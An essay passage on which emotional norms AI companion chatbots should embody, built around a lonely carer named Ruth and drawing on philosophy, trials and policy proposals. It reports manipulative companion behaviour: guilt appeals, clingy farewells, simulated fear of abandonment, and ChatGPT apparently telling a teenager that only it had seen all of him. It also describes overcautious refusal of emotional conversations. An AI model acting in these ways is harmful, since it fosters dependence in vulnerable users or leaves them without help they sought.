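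Srinivasan thinks people often treat the question of whether a feeling fits the situation as a question about whether it is useful. In her example, an unfaithful lover tells his partner not to get angry because it will only make him cheat more. He may be right about the effect, but he has given her another reason to be angry. A chatbot makes a milder version of the same mistake if Ruth tells it that her brother-in-law broke his word and it replies that anger is bad for her sleep.

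On Srinivasan's account, anger is apt only if there has been a moral violation and the angry person knows about it, is angry because of it, and is angry in proportion to it. Lifelong fury over a white lie about someone's cooking would be out of proportion. A chatbot can rarely check any of this, since it has only one side of the story. But it can answer conditionally, by telling Ruth that anger makes sense if he promised to help and simply stopped. This takes her reason seriously and leaves open that he may be ill himself.

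Srinivasan uses "affective injustice" to describe having to choose between responding aptly to an injustice and improving one's own situation. A woman who loses a promotion because of her gender may have good reason to be angry, but her managers may dismiss her as shrill if she shows it. Advice to stay calm could then be sound, but only because of how they would treat her anger. If a chatbot gives her this advice without giving that reason, it makes her temper look like the problem.

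Gallegos (2021), in *Affective injustice and fundamental affective goods*, extends the concept of affective injustice beyond anger. He defines it as a morally objectionable deprivation of things that make an emotional life go well, and proposes that two of these, subjective well-being and apt emotion, are basic. The two can conflict. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, the drug soma keeps people content but unable to feel sadness or anger when these are called for. Most of the studies of companion chatbots measured something like subjective well-being and not apt emotion.

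It is harder to explain why someone who would rather be happy should care about aptness. Gallegos compares such a person to a basketball team that starts singing halfway through a match. The players still lose, whether or not they still care about basketball. But the comparison shows only that they played badly, and they may have been right to prefer singing. Ruth could likewise decide that at two in the morning comfort matters more to her than accuracy. *Reframing Affective Injustice* (Hildebrand and Jackson, 2025) challenges the emphasis on aptness differently, by giving priority to moral reasons. So philosophers offer no agreed test that a company could write into its model's instructions, but their distinctions can help the company avoid words like "valid" when it means only "understandable".

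### Who should have the last word?

Adults don't need permission to take comfort in sad songs or prayer, and Ruth has more reason than most to take comfort where she can find it. The philosophers Archer and Matheson (2020), whose work Gallegos summarises, give this argument for user autonomy some support. They defend "rights to feel", which are people's rights to determine their own emotional responses without undue pressure. Their example is a professional athlete from Northern Ireland who received abuse and death threats for refusing to wear a Remembrance Day poppy. They accept that people can reasonably criticise one another's emotions, so a mild question from a chatbot would hardly violate Ruth's rights, though a companion that begged or sulked whenever she tried to leave would come closer.

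But people can want something and also wish they didn't. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of offering a cigarette to someone who craves one but hopes to quit. The offer serves what the paper calls first-order agency but undermines second-order agency. Similarly, Ruth might want to keep talking until four and also want to get some sleep. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) suggests that competent users could choose in advance to let an AI override them, as Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast. Ruth could ask the chatbot to say goodnight at three whatever she says then. This is probably the best form of the autonomy view, although the company would still choose the default for everyone who never opens the settings.

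Those who want more protection doubt that users and companies are on equal terms. Muldoon and Parke base their case on the profit a company can make from prolonged loneliness. They also explain why telling users that a chatbot is software may not help much. The philosopher Tamar Gendler uses "alief" for an instinctive response that conflicts with what a person believes. Someone who knows that a companion has no feelings may still respond as if it did.

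Earp and colleagues compare the company to parents who hire a nanny. Parents who have to let the nanny go will normally prepare the child for the loss, because they care about the child. A company has no such concern for Ruth unless having it is profitable.

But Ruth is an adult, and randomised trials have not shown that companion chatbots make the average user lonelier. The conflict of interest is a stronger argument for restricting companies than for restricting her. Muldoon and Parke themselves trace much of the demand for these products to declining public investment in care and community life, and keeping Ruth away from a chatbot would not give her anyone to sit with her husband.

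When a chatbot's reply could make someone ill or put a life at risk, clinicians have the strongest claim to decide what it should imply about feelings. A chatbot that agrees with a paranoid suspicion can strengthen it. If a user wrote that she was thinking of harming herself, few people would want her preferences or her family's customs to determine the reply. Clinicians also know more than most people about how to question beliefs that can prolong ordinary distress, such as a jilted man's conviction that nobody could love him.

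Clinicians have less authority over most of what people confide. Those OpenAI consulted often disagreed even about serious conversations. Ruth's despair may be a fairly accurate response to what the next five years will bring. A psychiatrist can judge whether she is depressed, but isn't trained to judge how sad a good wife should be.

Pluralists object to any single authority because norms differ between cultures and one model answers millions of people. Earp and colleagues contrast a rural Chinese farming community, where neighbours may look after each other without keeping count, with a city apartment block, where they may owe each other little. "Could a neighbour sit with him for an hour?" is an ordinary question in the farming community but might seem presumptuous in the apartment block. Earp and colleagues also mention that people in Japan have held funerals for robotic companions, while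 a Confucian might be wary of any relationship with something that can't feel.

Archer and Matheson use the term "emotional imperialism" for cases in which a powerful group imposes its emotional norms on a weaker one and treats the weaker group's norms as deviant and inferior. A chatbot that presents only a narrow range of grief as normal comes close to the first part of this definition. It would meet the second part if it treated an unfamiliar way of mourning as a symptom.

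Adapting to each culture solves only part of the problem. Ruth's relatives may believe a wife should nurse her husband without complaint, and she may be writing at night because she no longer agrees. A model that guessed her culture from her name or language could repeat the rule she wants to escape. It would do better to ask how the people around her see the situation and whether she thinks they are right.

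The four positions conflict less if each applies to a different part of the problem. Clinicians should set the limits where a reply could endanger someone. Regulators should restrict how companies profit from users' guilt and dependence, since companies have little reason to restrict themselves. Users should make the final decision about ordinary feelings, where no expert knows the right answer. Companies should still publish the norms they train for, so that people who disagree can object before a model answers millions of users.

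### Friend, partner or therapist

What a chatbot should do may also depend on its role. Earp and colleagues imagine a user who tells a chatbot that they feel lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot says it can't discuss the user's personal life and recommends looking elsewhere. This would look like a malfunction if the chatbot were a mental health screener in a wellness app, but it might be a reasonable boundary if the chatbot were a maths tutor. Even then, the user could feel embarrassed about having said too much.

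One account of relational norms starts from four functions that human relationships can serve. Care means helping according to need, without expecting a particular benefit in return. Transaction means a fair exchange. Hierarchy coordinates people with unequal authority, and mating covers sexual and romantic bonds. Each kind of relationship has relational norms, which are shared expectations about which functions it should and should not serve. In the United States, for instance, people expect siblings to care for each other a great deal but not to keep track of what they owe each other.

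The table applies this account to Ruth's remark. The replies are invented.

| Role | What people usually expect from a human in it | A reply that suits the role | A reply that abuses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | Care, with no payment | "I'm glad it helps. Who else knows how hard this has got?" | "Your other friends don't get you the way I do." |
| Partner | Strong mutual care, and romance | "I love our talks. I also want you to have someone who can hold your hand." | "Then you don't need anyone else." |
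| Therapist | Help for a fee, some authority, no romance | "What is it like to feel understood here? When did you last feel it with someone?" | "I think about you between sessions." |

The therapist is probably the easiest role for a chatbot to fill honestly. Patients know that they are paying, and a professional can meet their needs without loving them. Earp and colleagues note that patients sometimes develop romantic feelings for human therapists and could do the same with a chatbot. The roles of friend and partner are harder. Friends don't normally charge for listening, and a companion's apparent care may stop when a subscription ends. Partners are supposed to look after each other, but Earp and colleagues assume that current AI systems have no welfare, so if a companion asks Ruth for comfort, she does the work of a partner for something that can't benefit from it.

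This account also helps explain the distress after Replika removed erotic role-play. The app went from serving both care and mating to serving only care, as if a wife had suddenly decided to be only a friend.

Earp and colleagues stress that their model describes what people expect and does not show that those expectations are right. People in some places expect a little jealousy from a partner, but that is no reason to build it into an app. General assistants pose another problem because they play several roles in one conversation. Ruth may have started using ChatGPT as a secretary, to fill in a benefits form, and been talking to it as a friend an hour later. Earp and colleagues want companies to state which roles they intend, remind users of those roles when a conversation goes beyond them, and survey users about whether a product's role has changed.

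They recognise that reminding users of a companion's programming and price involves a dilemma. Users who are reminded often may be hurt to learn that the companion doesn't really care, but those who are seldom reminded may reveal more than they otherwise would.

Reinecke and Earp propose finding out what people expect of AI in each role before deciding how it should behave. For example, one group would rate how much care an AI friend ought to provide. The researchers would then test whether those ratings predict how another group judges particular acts, such as an AI companion teasing a user for being sad. This would come close to measuring emotional norms for chatbots directly, but it would not settle which norms to adopt, because people can get used to being treated badly.

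### Rules that bring their own norms

Shi and colleagues want regulators to look at how people's habits change over months rather than at single conversations. They would first make clear that the rules for companion chatbots also cover general assistants. Their 28-day trial supports this, because people's preferences shifted after they used ChatGPT, even though it had not been instructed to act as a companion. General assistants have different financial incentives from companion chatbots. This difference matters for rules against guilt appeals, which suit a business that sells attachment, but it matters less for changes in whom people confide in, which can result from ordinary use.

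A drawback of wider coverage is that some companies would probably avoid the extra duties by making their assistants refuse emotional conversations. Ruth would then get the brush-off that Earp and colleagues describe, which would imply that she shouldn't bring her feelings to an assistant at all.

Shi and colleagues also propose two kinds of notice. When people sign up, the company would tell them that using the chatbot may reduce their preference for human connection and that AI is no substitute for it. Later, the chatbot would notify them whenever a conversation moved from a task to emotional support. The first notice would be cheap and some evidence supports it, though the trial measured only what people said they would prefer. This notice implies that preferring people is healthier, which many users would accept.

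The second notice is riskier, and Shi and colleagues cite no test of it. Suppose Ruth mentions, while filling in the benefits form, that she hasn't slept properly since spring, and a message tells her that the conversation has become emotionally supportive. She might find this useful, or she might feel caught doing something improper. A monthly summary would give her much the same information without interrupting her as she confides.

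The evidence for their proposal to limit what a chatbot remembers from emotional conversations is mixed. They argue that memory builds familiarity and speeds up attachment, but the Google DeepMind study found no sign that it makes people more accepting of seeking care from AI. A limit could still reduce the inappropriate agreement that comes with user profiles, and it would protect privacy. Muldoon and Parke cite a Mozilla Foundation review of 11 romantic chatbots, over 90 percent of which sold user data to third parties. But without memory, Ruth would have to explain her husband's illness again every night. The limit would also imply that a chatbot should never know her well, and she may reasonably want to decide that for herself.

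Shi and colleagues would require independent audits of whether heavy emotional use is associated with less human contact or more loneliness across the population. Such audits could reveal changes that no single conversation shows, but it would be hard to separate cause from effect, as it is with the existing surveys. Auditors could learn more if companies randomly varied a feature and tracked the results, with users' consent. An audit that measured only human contact would also count a housebound man's chatbot use as a failure, even if he was content with it.

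One of their proposals is that companies stop rewarding emotional conversations for how long users stay or how often they return. An inspector would find this hard to verify, but it would change the company's incentives and impose almost no feeling rule on users, leaving Ruth to decide what to feel.

Knox and colleagues start from the product's design and analyse four potentially harmful traits in detail: relationships without a natural end, the risk that a company will withdraw the product, behaviour that suggests a fear of abandonment, and a tendency to make users feel protective. They present the links between these traits and harm as hypotheses for others to test. Their evidence for the first trait includes a Replika user who cared about his companion and suddenly realised it might cease to exist without him. He stopped talking to it for a day because he couldn't bear to ignore the problem.

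A programmed ending might spare people that kind of open-ended duty, but it could also cause the grief it was meant to prevent. Knox and colleagues point to the Tamagotchi, a digital pet popular in the 1990s. Children were upset when neglected pets died, but some well-tended pets grew up, found a partner and left. A companion could leave happily too. The norm would then be that attachment to a chatbot should be temporary, like attachment to a good teacher. That may suit a teenager, but it would be cruel to Ruth if her companion left the year her husband died.

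The case for removing simulated fear of abandonment is stronger, given the evidence on clingy farewells and users' guilt about leaving. The main drawback would be that some lonely people like to feel needed, even by software.

Recommendations from civil society focus on what a companion may say about itself. In *AI Companions*, written for All Tech Is Human, Polgar and Ferentinos recommend prohibiting emotional manipulation for profit, discouraging claims of permanence such as "I'll always be here for you", and ruling out the line "I'm the only one who understands you". They also recommend that companions respond with restraint rather than more intimacy when users show signs of grief, crisis or obsessive use.

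These recommendations draw on comments from more than 25 experts and on what the organisation calls a non-scientific survey of 108 people in its community. Of the respondents, 73.3 percent worried about over-dependence, and only 13.9 percent expected companions to have a net positive effect on society over the next ten years. These figures show what people interested in responsible technology fear, but not how often it happens. Shi and colleagues give a more serious reason for concern about chatbots that claim to understand a user as no one else does. They quote the Senate testimony of the Raine family, whose 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to the testimony, ChatGPT told Adam that his brother had met only the version of him that Adam let him see, while ChatGPT had seen everything. One case can't establish what caused a death, but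 a chatbot has no good reason to say this to anyone.

Users would lose little from a ban on such claims beyond some romantic role-play. The ban implies that nobody should have only one confidant, and many happily married people would disagree. That norm is easier to justify when the confidant is a chatbot rather than a spouse, because the company can change the chatbot overnight.

### "You're the only one who understands"

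The ban covers what the chatbot says about itself, but in this case Ruth said it first. The chatbot could still break the spirit of the rule by agreeing with her. It could also follow the rule by reciting that it is a language model and that she should see friends, but this might leave her feeling foolish as well as alone.

A better reply might be: "I'm glad it helps to talk. Looking after him by yourself would wear most people out. I only know what you tell me, though, and I can't sit with him on Saturday. Is there anyone who could?" This reply isn't neutral, because it implies that her exhaustion fits her situation and that it's all right for her to expect help. But it doesn't tell her that her affection for the chatbot is a mistake, and she can ignore the question.

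Whether the reply is good enough depends partly on what it is compared with. Knox and colleagues count someone as harmed by a companion if they would have been better off without it or with a more responsibly designed one. Ruth is probably better off with this reply than with none at two in the morning. She may be worse off than she would have been with a chatbot that also told her about respite care, although Knox and colleagues do not count a mere failure to benefit someone as harm.

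If Ruth says the same thing every week for six months and gradually stops mentioning anyone else, the chatbot ought to respond differently. It needs a record of earlier conversations to detect the change. Two of Shi and colleagues' aims therefore conflict, because a strict limit on memory would prevent the chatbot from detecting the trajectory they want regulators to watch. Ruth could resolve the conflict for herself by choosing to keep a record and asking the chatbot to tell her if her life seems to be narrowing. A regulator could require companies to offer that choice.

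The same words from a 30-year-old man whose sister rings every Sunday could call for a different reply. He may mean that his sister argues with him and the chatbot doesn't. The chatbot could ask what she gets wrong, and whether she ever gets anything right.

In Ruth's case, the remark may be true. Her friends may have stopped calling, and her brother-in-law may have decided that she is coping. Her loneliness would then fit the facts, and so would some anger. A guideline that treats her attachment to the chatbot as the main problem would repeat the mistake Srinivasan describes, by making Ruth responsible for managing her feelings better when other people have left her to handle everything else alone.
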